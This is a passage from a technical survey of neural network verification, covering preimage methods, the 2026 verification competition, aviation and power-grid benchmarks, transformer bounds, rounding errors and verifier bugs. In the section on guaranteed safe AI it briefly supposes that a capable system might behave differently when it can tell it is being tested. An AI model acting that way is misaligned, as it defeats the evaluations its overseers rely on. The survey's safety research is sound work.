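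Kotha and colleagues also used INVPROP to find the states from which a controlled system would hit an obstacle. For a system with two state variables, they enclosed the states that lead to a collision ten steps later. The enclosure was 1.46 times as large as the true set, whose size they estimated by sampling, while an earlier method's was about 4,000 times as large. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the analysis took 214 seconds for a single step. They expect that in higher dimensions the method will work best with boxes and poorly with more complicated shapes.

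*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates preimages from inside as well as outside. It uses the linear lower bound to find a first safe region, then splits on inputs or neurons and repeats this in each part. The result is a union of non-overlapping polytopes (regions with flat sides). In the two-input network, splitting on both neurons makes f linear in each of the four cases, so the safe part of each case is a polygon. Together the polygons cover exactly the safe 96.8% of the box.

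Approximating the preimage takes much less time than computing it exactly. For a small network that assigns positions to one of four parking areas, an exact method took 53 minutes on average. PREMAP took about one second to find an inner approximation that covered 95% of the preimage.

The computation required rises quickly with the radius, though. The table shows results for an MNIST classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, and the target was to cover 75% of the inputs in the box that keep the correct class.

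| Radius | Polytopes | Share of correct inputs covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 s |
| 0.07 | 40 | 76% | 29 s |
| 0.08 | 290 | 75% | 218 s |
| 0.09 | 563 | 75% | 366 s |

Zhang and colleagues' bounds prove that every input in a polytope is safe, but their program estimates the volume of the polytopes by sampling. Their guarantees are therefore not fully exact, although they describe them that way. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that these volumes aren't exact and add confidence intervals, which were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks with 2,000 samples.

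PREMAP2 also lets users give more weight to likely or dangerous inputs. It can handle convolutional networks and has been tested on patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels in small images. The pixels in a patch, which could represent a sticker or sunlight on a traffic sign, can take any colour. Such a region has a large radius but far fewer dimensions than the whole image.

A third approach gives only statistical guarantees about the region itself. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) use randomised decision trees to propose safe regions. The guarantees apply to how pure these regions are and how much of the preimage they cover.

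### Covering a region with verified balls

One can also look for the largest safe box around a given centre instead of fixing the box in advance. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this by solving for the nearest counterexample, whose distance from the centre is the maximal safe radius. It then moves the centre to find a larger box. In the two-input network, moving the centre from the origin to (−1, 0) increases the maximal safe radius from 1.5 to 2.

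LEVIS has two variants. LEVIS-α finds counterexamples in opposite directions from the centre, moves the centre to their average, and repeats until the radius stops changing. LEVIS-β collects many safe boxes, placing each new centre outside those it has already found.

Chehade and colleagues tested both variants on a power-grid network with three inputs and fewer than 100 neurons. LEVIS-α found radii three to nine times as large as those found by methods that keep the centre fixed. For image classifiers with 894 neurons, one search for the nearest counterexample took 1.34 seconds on MNIST and 5.96 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.48 and 17.47 seconds for a standard mixed-integer solver. These are speed-ups of 7.8 and 2.9 times. In the abstract of the conference version, Chehade, Li and colleagues (2025) claim a speed-up of up to 17 times.

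The faster searches weaken the guarantee. They first use a solver that may stop at a local optimum, then fix most neurons as active or inactive according to its solution. The search is guaranteed to find the nearest counterexample only if those neurons have the same states at that counterexample. Otherwise it may miss a nearer one, which would lie inside the box reported as safe. The errors reported in tests were small, at most 0.004, but that doesn't prove that a particular box is safe.

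Covering a region this way is realistic only in low dimensions. Most of the boxes that LEVIS-β found on MNIST had radii below 0.07. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a box of radius 0.07 contains about one part in 10^669 of the 784-dimensional input space, so no feasible number of boxes could cover a noticeable share of it. LEVIS-α also becomes slow in high dimensions, because each round needs two searches per input dimension. On CIFAR-10, one round takes 6,144 searches, or about ten hours at 5.96 seconds each, although searches along a fixed direction may be faster.

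### Robustness at every input

Global robustness would remove the need to choose centres, because it requires the network to be robust at every input. Taken literally, this requirement rules out every useful classifier, since only a classifier that always gives the same answer can meet it. Suppose a classifier assigns two points in a box to different classes. If we move from one to the other in steps smaller than ε, the prediction must change at some step. The points before and after that step are less than ε apart but get different predictions, so the classifier isn't robust at either. This holds for every ε above zero.

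Either of two changes to the definition fixes this. Leino and colleagues (2021) let the classifier abstain near a boundary, and require any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. Athavale and colleagues (2024) instead require robustness only for predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold.

A classifier whose scores are 1-Lipschitz in L-infinity can satisfy both definitions, because moving the input by at most ε changes the difference between any two scores by at most 2ε. For the first definition, suppose the classifier abstains whenever the top score leads by ε or less. Such a move then can't change the prediction from one class to another, because the difference between their scores would have to go from above ε to below −ε, a change of more than 2ε. For the second definition, a prediction counts as confident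 if its lead exceeds 2ε, the threshold given by the margin rule for such networks.

The two-input network has the same limit of 2ε on how much f can change. If the sign of f determines the class and ε is 0.05, it is enough to abstain whenever f is between −0.05 and 0.05. Along most of the boundary at x1 = 1.5, the abstention strip is only 0.05 wide.

For an ordinary ReLU network, a verifier has to compare two copies of the network on nearby inputs, as Katz and colleagues did. The confidence threshold adds a condition on the output of one copy. If confidence is a softmax probability, which is computed from the network's output scores, a confidence of at least 0.9 implies that the top score exceeds every other score by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. A verifier can use this linear condition instead of the softmax formula. Some less confident inputs may also meet the condition, but a proof that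 covers them is still valid for the confident ones.

Neither definition requires correct predictions, and a classifier that always abstains, or is never confident, satisfies them trivially. A proof of global robustness is therefore informative only alongside the network's accuracy and the share of realistic inputs on which it answers confidently.

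## Where safety-critical fields need these guarantees

Verification takes so much computation that Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend it for settings where a failure would threaten safety or security. For less critical uses, they suggest diagnostic methods that approximate a network's decisions.

The 2026 verification competition included networks from several safety-critical fields. The table shows the results Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN, the winning tool. These are all research benchmarks, so a proof doesn't mean that a regulator has approved the network.

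| Network | Property | Inputs that vary | Verified | Falsified | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | Estimate is stable, moves in the right direction or stays in an expected range | 2–16 for stability | 45 | 17 | 62 |
| Second network from Collins Aerospace | Not described | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Power-grid predictor | Constraint violations stay within a tolerance | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 69 |
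| Object detector | Detector still finds the object | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 72 |
| Indoor robot camera | Class does not change | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Chatbot filter | Sentence stays in the positive class | 30 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | Class does not change | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |

### Aviation: how long a part will last

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied formal verification in a joint project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). Their example was a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), maintenance staff on the ground would use the estimate. An estimate that is too long could leave a worn part in service.

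Collins also contributed this use case to the verification competition. The benchmark has three convolutional networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Each network reads 400 to 800 numbers, which are sensor measurements from several successive time steps. Ladner and colleagues describe three types of property:

- **Robustness:** the estimate must stay stable when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
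- **Monotonicity:** the estimate must move in the right direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20%. For example, stronger vibration should not increase the expected life.
- **If-then:** the estimate must lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

The robustness and monotonicity properties are local, because each applies around a single recorded point. The box for a robustness property has at most 16 dimensions, and all other inputs keep their recorded values. A proof therefore covers faults in a few readings but not a disturbance that affects every sensor.

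Seven tools decided all 62 instances, and one of them, nnenum, did so without a GPU. The counterexamples were also easy to find. SobolBox found all 17 by sampling and optimisation.

The second Collins benchmark has a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million input values, about as many as a 640 × 640 colour image. Four tools falsified all six instances. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of this benchmark, so the property and the size of the box are unclear. Since none of the results is a proof, they are little evidence of whether verifiers can handle networks with so many inputs.

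### What aviation guidance says about proofs

Developers of conventional aircraft software trace their code to written requirements and measure how much of it their tests run. Cofer (2023) explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* why neither practice works for a neural network. No single weight corresponds to a requirement. Tests also reach 100% coverage too easily, since almost any input runs all of the code that multiplies the matrices. Full coverage therefore can't rule out unintended behaviour that the network learned in training.

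A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is writing a standard to fill this gap. Its name is ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In Cofer's outline of the 2023 draft, developers first define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system will work. After training, they examine the network's behaviour in three situations:

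- Generalisation concerns new inputs that lie between the training examples.
- Stability concerns small disturbances around the training examples.
- Robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain.

The draft's "stability" is therefore close to what verification researchers call local robustness, while "robustness" means something different.

Cofer, of Collins, proposed starting with two groups of applications. For functions whose failure would have only minor effects, black-box testing might be enough. For more critical functions, he would at first allow only networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum, which excludes images. Developers would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data.

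The domain of such a simple network is a box, so a verifier could in principle cover all of it. Dense testing is feasible only with very few inputs. At 100 values per input, a network with two inputs needs 10,000 tests, and one with five needs 10 billion.

Cofer also describes a research study that used the Marabou verifier to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Marabou found that the network always turned away from the other aircraft when both flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but that it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. In a separate demonstration, Collins paired a neural-network planner with a backup planner and a monitor that chose between them, so safety did not depend on the network alone.

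EASA concluded from ForMuLA that formal methods can help meet some key certification objectives in its guidance for machine learning. It recommended no particular tool and said the tools must scale better. The guidance is in a concept paper, now in its second issue, for systems that assist people or work together with them.

Another project, MLEAP, looked for practical ways to meet these objectives. Its three use cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, ACAS Xu and visual inspection during maintenance. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* calls the concept papers the basis of the agency's guidance, but says several areas need more research to identify practicable means of compliance. EASA planned to use the findings in its rulemaking on AI, and in November 2025 it published a first proposal for consultation.

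The joint standard is also still under development, according to Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (2026). The US Federal Aviation Administration has started with individual applications and plans broader standards later.

### Power grids

Grid operators repeatedly choose how much power each generator should produce to meet demand as cheaply as possible without overloading equipment. The full problem, called AC optimal power flow, has nonlinear constraints. A neural network can predict a solution faster than a solver can compute one, but the prediction may violate those constraints.

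The ml4acopf benchmark tests four kinds of constraint: power balance at each node and limits on transmission lines, generators and voltage. The inputs are the active and reactive power of every load, and the input box surrounds a load profile that has a valid solution. The largest network has 402 inputs, two for each of its 201 loads.

The verifier has to prove that the worst violation stays within a tolerance. For example, if a line has a limit of 100 megawatts and the tolerance is 2 megawatts, the predicted flow must not exceed 102 megawatts for any input in the box. A verified prediction can still exceed the line's limit slightly.

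Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark's networks have two parts. The first predicts the solution using only ReLUs, and the second calculates the violations using squares, sines and cosines, so verifiers have to bound these functions as well as ReLUs. α,β-CROWN decided 68 of the 69 instances, while SuperSimple, which does not split, decided 17.

The six counterexamples do not measure how often the predictions fail. The benchmark's proposers chose only box sizes and tolerances that withstood a simple gradient attack. They also acknowledge that their changes to the loads do not exactly follow physical laws. A box lets every load vary independently, so a counterexample may combine loads that would never occur together. A proof still covers every realistic combination inside the box.

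### Cameras on vehicles and robots

Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera image in which turning one pixel green changes a classifier's label for a traffic light from red to green. They call the example arguably artificial, but add that some modern cars have misread real traffic signs.

Proofs for road perception remain limited to small networks or very restricted input changes. No tool verified any instance of the competition's traffic-sign benchmark. Four tools decided all 39 instances of another benchmark, which tests a traffic-sign detector, but only two input dimensions vary in it.

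The object-detection benchmark uses a reduced version of YOLOv2 on 52 × 52 pixel images. A full-HD colour image has about 770 times as many values. The property requires at least one of the detector's boxes to identify the original object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN verified 66 of 72 instances. These proofs show that the detector still detects the object, but they don't rule out false detections of other objects. Ladner and colleagues do not state the radius of the input regions.

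A new benchmark on adaptive cruise control shows that a tool's verdict can depend on tiny numerical differences. α,β-CROWN verified 34 of its 50 instances, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each falsified 17, so at least one instance received both verdicts. None of the tools lost points, probably because the competition tolerates counterexamples that narrowly miss the output condition.

The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor robot's network still recognises an object when the camera moves or turns slightly. Each input region is a box whose sides are the calculated ranges of the pixel values during the movement. α,β-CROWN verified 93 of 100 instances. However, Ladner and colleagues give example movements of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees, and a proof at that scale covers much less than the vibration of a moving robot.

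### What the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 24029-2 require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify a perturbation radius or require a formal proof, so a developer could try to comply through testing and other safeguards.

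These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

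Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, but EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write the rules for each sector. For a neural network in an aircraft, EASA's rules therefore matter more than the text of Article 15.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods when assessing the robustness of neural networks. A company that follows it will therefore attempt proofs. But the standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it.

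### Text classifiers and their embeddings

A small change to a sentence is harder to define than a small change to an image, because words have no natural numerical scale. The safeNLP benchmark avoids this problem by verifying a small classifier that receives sentences as lists of numbers, called embeddings. One of its two tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, which matters because EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The other concerns medical questions, where a chatbot might give harmful advice.

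Ladner and colleagues describe how the proposers construct each input region:

1. They take a sentence from the positive class and generate variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
2. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, converts each variant into an embedding. The classifier receives 30 numbers.
3. The smallest box that contains all these embeddings becomes the input region.

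In two dimensions, variants at (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.7) would give a box from 0.2 to 0.3 along one axis and from 0.4 to 0.7 along the other. Because its sides differ in length, the box fits the variants more closely than a cube would, but most of its points may not correspond to any sentence.

The classifier must assign the positive class to every point in the box. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 1,080 instances. They proved 418 and found counterexamples to the other 662 (61%), even though the proposers had trained the classifiers against attacks inside such boxes. SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples but proved only 161 of the other 418 instances.

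These classifiers have one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,000 parameters. The proofs do not cover Sentence-BERT, which produces the embeddings, or the chatbot that writes the answers. One proposal is to use verified classifiers as filters in larger systems. For example, a filter could detect the question "Are you a robot?" and trigger a fixed, truthful reply in place of the chatbot's own answer. The guarantee would still depend on the embeddings.

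### Why transformers are harder to verify

Modern language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. For each position in the input, attention computes a weighted average of values from all positions. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, whereas the weights of an ordinary layer are fixed, so a verifier must bound products in which both factors vary.

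A small example shows how bounds become loose. Suppose attention gives each of two positions a score between −1 and 1. It converts the scores s1 and s2 into weights with the softmax function, so the first weight is

1/(1 + e^(s2 − s1)).

Each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88, and the two always add up to 1. If the value at both positions is 1, the weighted average is exactly 1. But interval bounds treat the weights as independent and give a range from 0.24 to 1.76. In a transformer with many layers, later layers would start from such loose ranges.

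The competition's two vision transformers are therefore very small. One has two layers and the other has three. Each has three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) and at most 76,000 parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers and about 1,600 times as many parameters.

The proposal also replaces layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the current input. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed numbers, so a verifier can treat it as a linear step.

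Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances undecided at a radius of 1/255. The proposers had left out images that simpler bounds could easily verify and most of those for which an attack found a counterexample, so the share α,β-CROWN verified is not a certified accuracy. The two transformers classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their certified accuracies cannot exceed those figures.

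Verification difficulty depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of parameters. The competition's benchmark of image generators includes vision transformers and networks with up to 68 million parameters, but each has only five inputs. α,β-CROWN decided 20 of the benchmark's 21 instances. Language models have many more layers and take long sequences of embeddings as input. *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a way of bounding larger language models, described in its title as a step "towards" verifying large GPT models.

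### Using several GPUs

Verifying large networks also takes a lot of memory. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN stores the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds, and standard implementations need both on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons takes about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They split this load across GPUs with two methods adapted from large-model training.

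Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the coefficients across GPUs. With two GPUs, it reduced the peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. To limit communication between the GPUs, the program uses interval bounds for some hidden layers. The final bounds are still sound but can be much looser. They differed from the single-GPU bounds by up to 792 on a network with six hidden layers and by at most 5.64 on networks with four.

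Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the stored weights across GPUs. The GPUs assemble each layer's full weights just before using them and delete the assembled copy afterwards. The calculation is otherwise unchanged, so the bounds are identical to those from one GPU. On wide networks, this reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also used it with branch and bound to complete a proof for a CIFAR-100 image classifier.

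During branch and bound, the slopes that α-CROWN optimises for each neuron take up most of the memory, and neither method solves this problem. More memory also does not tighten the bounds or reduce the number of cases. These experiments show that larger networks can be processed, but not that a verifier could prove a useful property of a large language model.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

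Some researchers want mathematical guarantees for general-purpose AI as well. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose an approach with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

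The guarantee should be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome. Supporters argue for this because a general-purpose system will meet situations that its testers never tried, and a capable system might behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. They also argue that developers of powerful AI should estimate the probability of failure, as engineers in other safety-critical fields do.

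A verified controller is a small example of the same idea. The equations of motion are the world model, the set of unsafe states gives the specification, and a barrier function can provide the proof. The proposal extends this approach from systems with a few state variables to systems that could affect people, computer networks or biology.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that this extension will not work for the most serious threats. A proof concerns symbols in a model, so its conclusion holds in the world only as far as the model is accurate. For example, nobody has a model of the human body that could prove a new molecule is harmless, and even with one, the starting conditions would have to be measured accurately enough. Dickson also argues that supplying a proof with a physical machine is not enough, since someone has to keep inspecting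 the machine to confirm that it still matches the model.

Supporters can reply that a useful model doesn't have to be exact. A model can include a range of possible behaviours, just as closed-loop verification uses sets of states, and a probabilistic model can represent uncertainty. This works if the ranges are wide enough to include the system's real behaviour and narrow enough that useful properties can still be proved.

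But the probability that the model is wrong limits the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, but the model has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that matters. The total probability of harm could then be slightly above 1%. A better verifier would hardly change this figure, so most of the remaining effort would have to go into testing the model.

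Another reply is to choose properties that require modelling much less of the world. For a DNA synthesis machine, one could prove that its software never starts without a valid authorisation, instead of predicting what every DNA sequence would do in the body. Formal methods already work well for software. Such a proof would not show that the people who grant authorisations make good decisions, or that nobody can tamper with the hardware.

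A separate program can also check a large model's plan before anything carries it out, which avoids having to compute bounds for a transformer with billions of parameters. If the plan moves a robot arm that must stay inside a marked area, the check could be a short geometric calculation. No one has a specification of harm that would let a program check, with similar confidence, an AI system that writes persuasive messages to millions of people.

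## What a verified result leaves out

A "verified" verdict applies only to inputs in the stated box, and most tools assume that the network computes in exact real numbers. In deployment, a disturbance may move the input outside the box, and the computer rounds almost every number it calculates. The verifier itself may also contain bugs.

### Real disturbances rarely fit a box

A small change in a scene can change some pixel values by the full range. Suppose a photograph shows a black post against a white wall. If the camera moves enough to shift the image by one pixel, the pixels along one edge of the post turn from white to black. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity ball centered on the first image needs a radius of 1 to include the second, and a ball of that size contains every possible image.

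Other everyday changes also move an input outside the usual box. Rotating a 32 × 32 image by 2.5 degrees moves its corners by about one pixel. Brightening an image by a tenth of the range changes each value by 25.5/255, more than three times the common CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Text has the same problem, since a new paraphrase of a sentence may have an embedding outside the box that encloses the known variants.

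The box also contains many inputs that never occur. A uniform change in brightness of up to 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image along a single line through a box with 3,072 dimensions. At nearly all the other points in the box, neighbouring pixels change independently, so a counterexample among them may not correspond to any change in lighting.

The network f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) shows how verifying over a box can mislead. Suppose a disturbance moves the input along the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 2). On this line, f is at least 1, so the property f(x) > 0 holds. But the smallest box around the line also contains (1, 2), where f is 0. A verifier would return "falsified" for the box because of an input that the disturbance can't produce.

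One remedy is to add a linear constraint to the box. Here 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 2 removes the point (1, 2), and the smallest value of f over the remaining region is 1. That region is no longer a box, so the verifier can't use the simple worst-case formula alone. It needs a linear program, or a multiplier for the constraint like the ones β-CROWN uses for splits. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of the VNN-LIB format could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, and that the developers of version 2.0 set out to fix this.

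### Putting a model of the disturbance before the network

Another remedy is to describe the disturbance by a few parameters, such as an angle or a distance, and prepend a function that turns them into the network's input. The verifier then checks the combined network over a box of parameters.

In the example, one parameter t between 0 and 1 is enough, with x1 = 1 − t and x2 = 2t. The combined network is

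3 − ReLU(1 + t) − ReLU(1 − 3t).

The first ReLU is always active. The second has the upper line 1 − t, so CROWN's lower bound is 3 − (1 + t) − (1 − t) = 1, which is exact.

For images, the added function is often a generative model, a network trained to produce images. The dist-shift benchmark in the 2026 competition uses one to apply shear, a distortion that slants a handwritten digit. The generative model takes the original digit and a list of numbers that encodes the distortion, and its output goes to an MNIST classifier. Each specification fixes the digit and lets the encoding vary within a ball around a typical shear for that digit. The combined network has 792 inputs, 784 for the digit's pixels and eight for the distortion.

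Six tools decided all 72 instances, verifying 64 and falsifying eight. As with the controller for taxiing aircraft, the proofs don't cover anything that the generative model can't produce. If that model produces digits that shearing wouldn't, a counterexample may come from a flaw in the generative model rather than in the classifier.

The competition's image-generator benchmark depends even more on the added networks. One network generates a picture of a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The property is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. If the first network places vehicles too near and the second overestimates distances by the same amount, the property holds although both networks are wrong.

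MetaRoom, the benchmark for indoor robot cameras, uses no generative model and instead projects a dense three-dimensional map of the scene onto the image for each camera position. This is easier to trust than a learned model if the map is accurate. However, the verifier receives only a range for each of the 5,376 pixel values and treats them as varying independently, even though a single number, the camera's position or angle, determines them all.

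This loss of information may be one reason the movements are so small. With a radius of 0.00001 metres, covering one centimetre of travel would take 500 boxes. With a radius of 0.00025 degrees, covering one degree of rotation would take 2,000, and covering every combination of the two would take a million. Including a camera model in the verified network would preserve the connection between the pixels, but the verifier would then have to bound the projection, in which a pixel can change colour abruptly when a nearer object moves in front.

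### How rounding can defeat a proof

Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant decimal digits. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store.

Consider a network with one input x between 1 and 2 that computes

h(x) = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000.

In real arithmetic h(x) equals x, so a verifier can prove that h is always positive. But near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000 and outputs 0. The proof is correct for the mathematical function, but the program violates the property on every input.

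Rounding also causes errors without such large numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). In real arithmetic it never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. It falls because the computer rounds the second denominator up from 16.0000029 to 16.0000038.

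Two 2021 papers, one by Jia and Rinard and the other by Zombori and colleagues, showed that rounding can invalidate the verdicts of complete verifiers. Szász and colleagues argued in 2025 that careful rounding inside the verifier is not enough, because the deployed program may perform the same operations in a different order or at a different precision.

Complete verifiers leave no slack to absorb rounding errors, but a more cautious method might. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a formally verified program that calculates in exact fractions. The program certifies a prediction over a Euclidean ball of radius ε when the winning class leads by more than Lε, where the Lipschitz constant L usually overestimates how fast the lead can shrink.

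Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between about 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii researchers normally use for these classifiers, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

Murray then altered the classifiers the same way as h above, adding a constant of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. The MNIST classifier's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. The program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the usual radius of 0.3, and the search found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. It found counterexamples to 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and to 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates. The true counts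 may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

Rounding therefore seems to matter little for normally trained 32-bit networks at practical radii. It matters much more if someone who wants to deceive the verifier can choose the weights.

### Tools that account for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix the problem, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error separately. In essence, the test becomes

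lead > Lε + D,

where D is a limit on the effect of rounding anywhere in the ball. The new program rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. It certifies somewhat fewer images. The loss was small except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the rounding error against a 64-bit run of the network recovered most of it.

The method covers fully connected layers with ReLUs and similar activation functions that need no rounding, so it excludes the sigmoid and tanh. It also works with Euclidean balls, and a ball with the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.141 contains an L-infinity box of radius only about 0.65/255.

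ERAN, an older verifier, accounts for rounding too. At 32-bit precision, its GPU version lost most of its certificates on most of Murray's models because its allowance for rounding was too large. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU.

A more direct approach is to verify the code that will run. General software verifiers analyse C programs using the computer's own arithmetic, and an engineer can state the property as an assertion in the code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 neural-network programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers in advance because they had either built them into the programs or tried every input, which is feasible for a function of one 32-bit number because it has only about four billion inputs.

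On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. More than a fifth of their verdicts were therefore wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and supplying code for missing mathematical functions such as tanh helped only slightly. Software verification addresses the right program but is far from practical for whole networks.

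### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Bugs in a verifier can invalidate its results even when its method is sound. Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 penalised answers in the main track of the 2026 competition.

| Tool | Penalised answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) and many others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54) and three others |
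| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Dist-shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no penalties.

The count includes both false claims of "verified" and missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, so its large total is weak evidence of false proofs.

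A penalty subtracts as many points as 15 correct answers add. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances, but its 86 penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

The organisers also tightened their check of counterexamples, because the old rules could accept two contradictory answers. In earlier years, a counterexample could miss the specification's limits by a small tolerance. For example, the property holds for the two-input network at ε = 1.4999, but the point (1.5, 0), which lies 0.0001 outside the box, gives f = 0. With a tolerance of that size, one tool could correctly prove the property while another received credit for "falsifying" it. The 2026 rules prevent this by allowing no tolerance on the input.

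### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Normally, the organisers can catch a false "verified" only if another tool finds a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, address this by training networks with counterexamples that they know and ordinary attacks miss:

1. They choose a random point in the box around an example and assign it a wrong class.
2. They train the network to misclassify that point by a small margin, because a large margin would make it easier for an attack to find.
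3. At the same time, they use adversarial training to make the network resist attacks in the rest of the box. Training against only the newest attack tended to undo earlier progress, so they also keep attacks from recent rounds.
4. They discard an instance if a stronger attack finds a counterexample, or if the network classifies the chosen point correctly after all.

Half of the original examples have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false. The full collection has 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks and has exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

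The competition's 2025 version lacked this safeguard. Kaulen and colleagues state in their report on that year that every instance had a counterexample. A developer who knew this could avoid errors by never returning "verified" on the benchmark.

The 2026 version of the benchmark had 60 instances and included properties that hold. Five tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, each verified 14 instances. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples but received one penalty, although its team had proposed the benchmark. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and scored higher because it received no penalties. NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight penalties.

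### "Verified" answers without proofs

In 2026, tools had to supply a counterexample with each "falsified" answer but didn't have to supply a proof with a "verified" one. Answering "verified" without a proof gains points on average if the chance of a penalty is below one in 16.

This matters most on the vision-transformer benchmark, where ACT claimed all 200 instances, 77 more than any other tool. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. Zhou and colleagues recount that in 2023 Marabou reported every instance of the benchmark as verified, a result that turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

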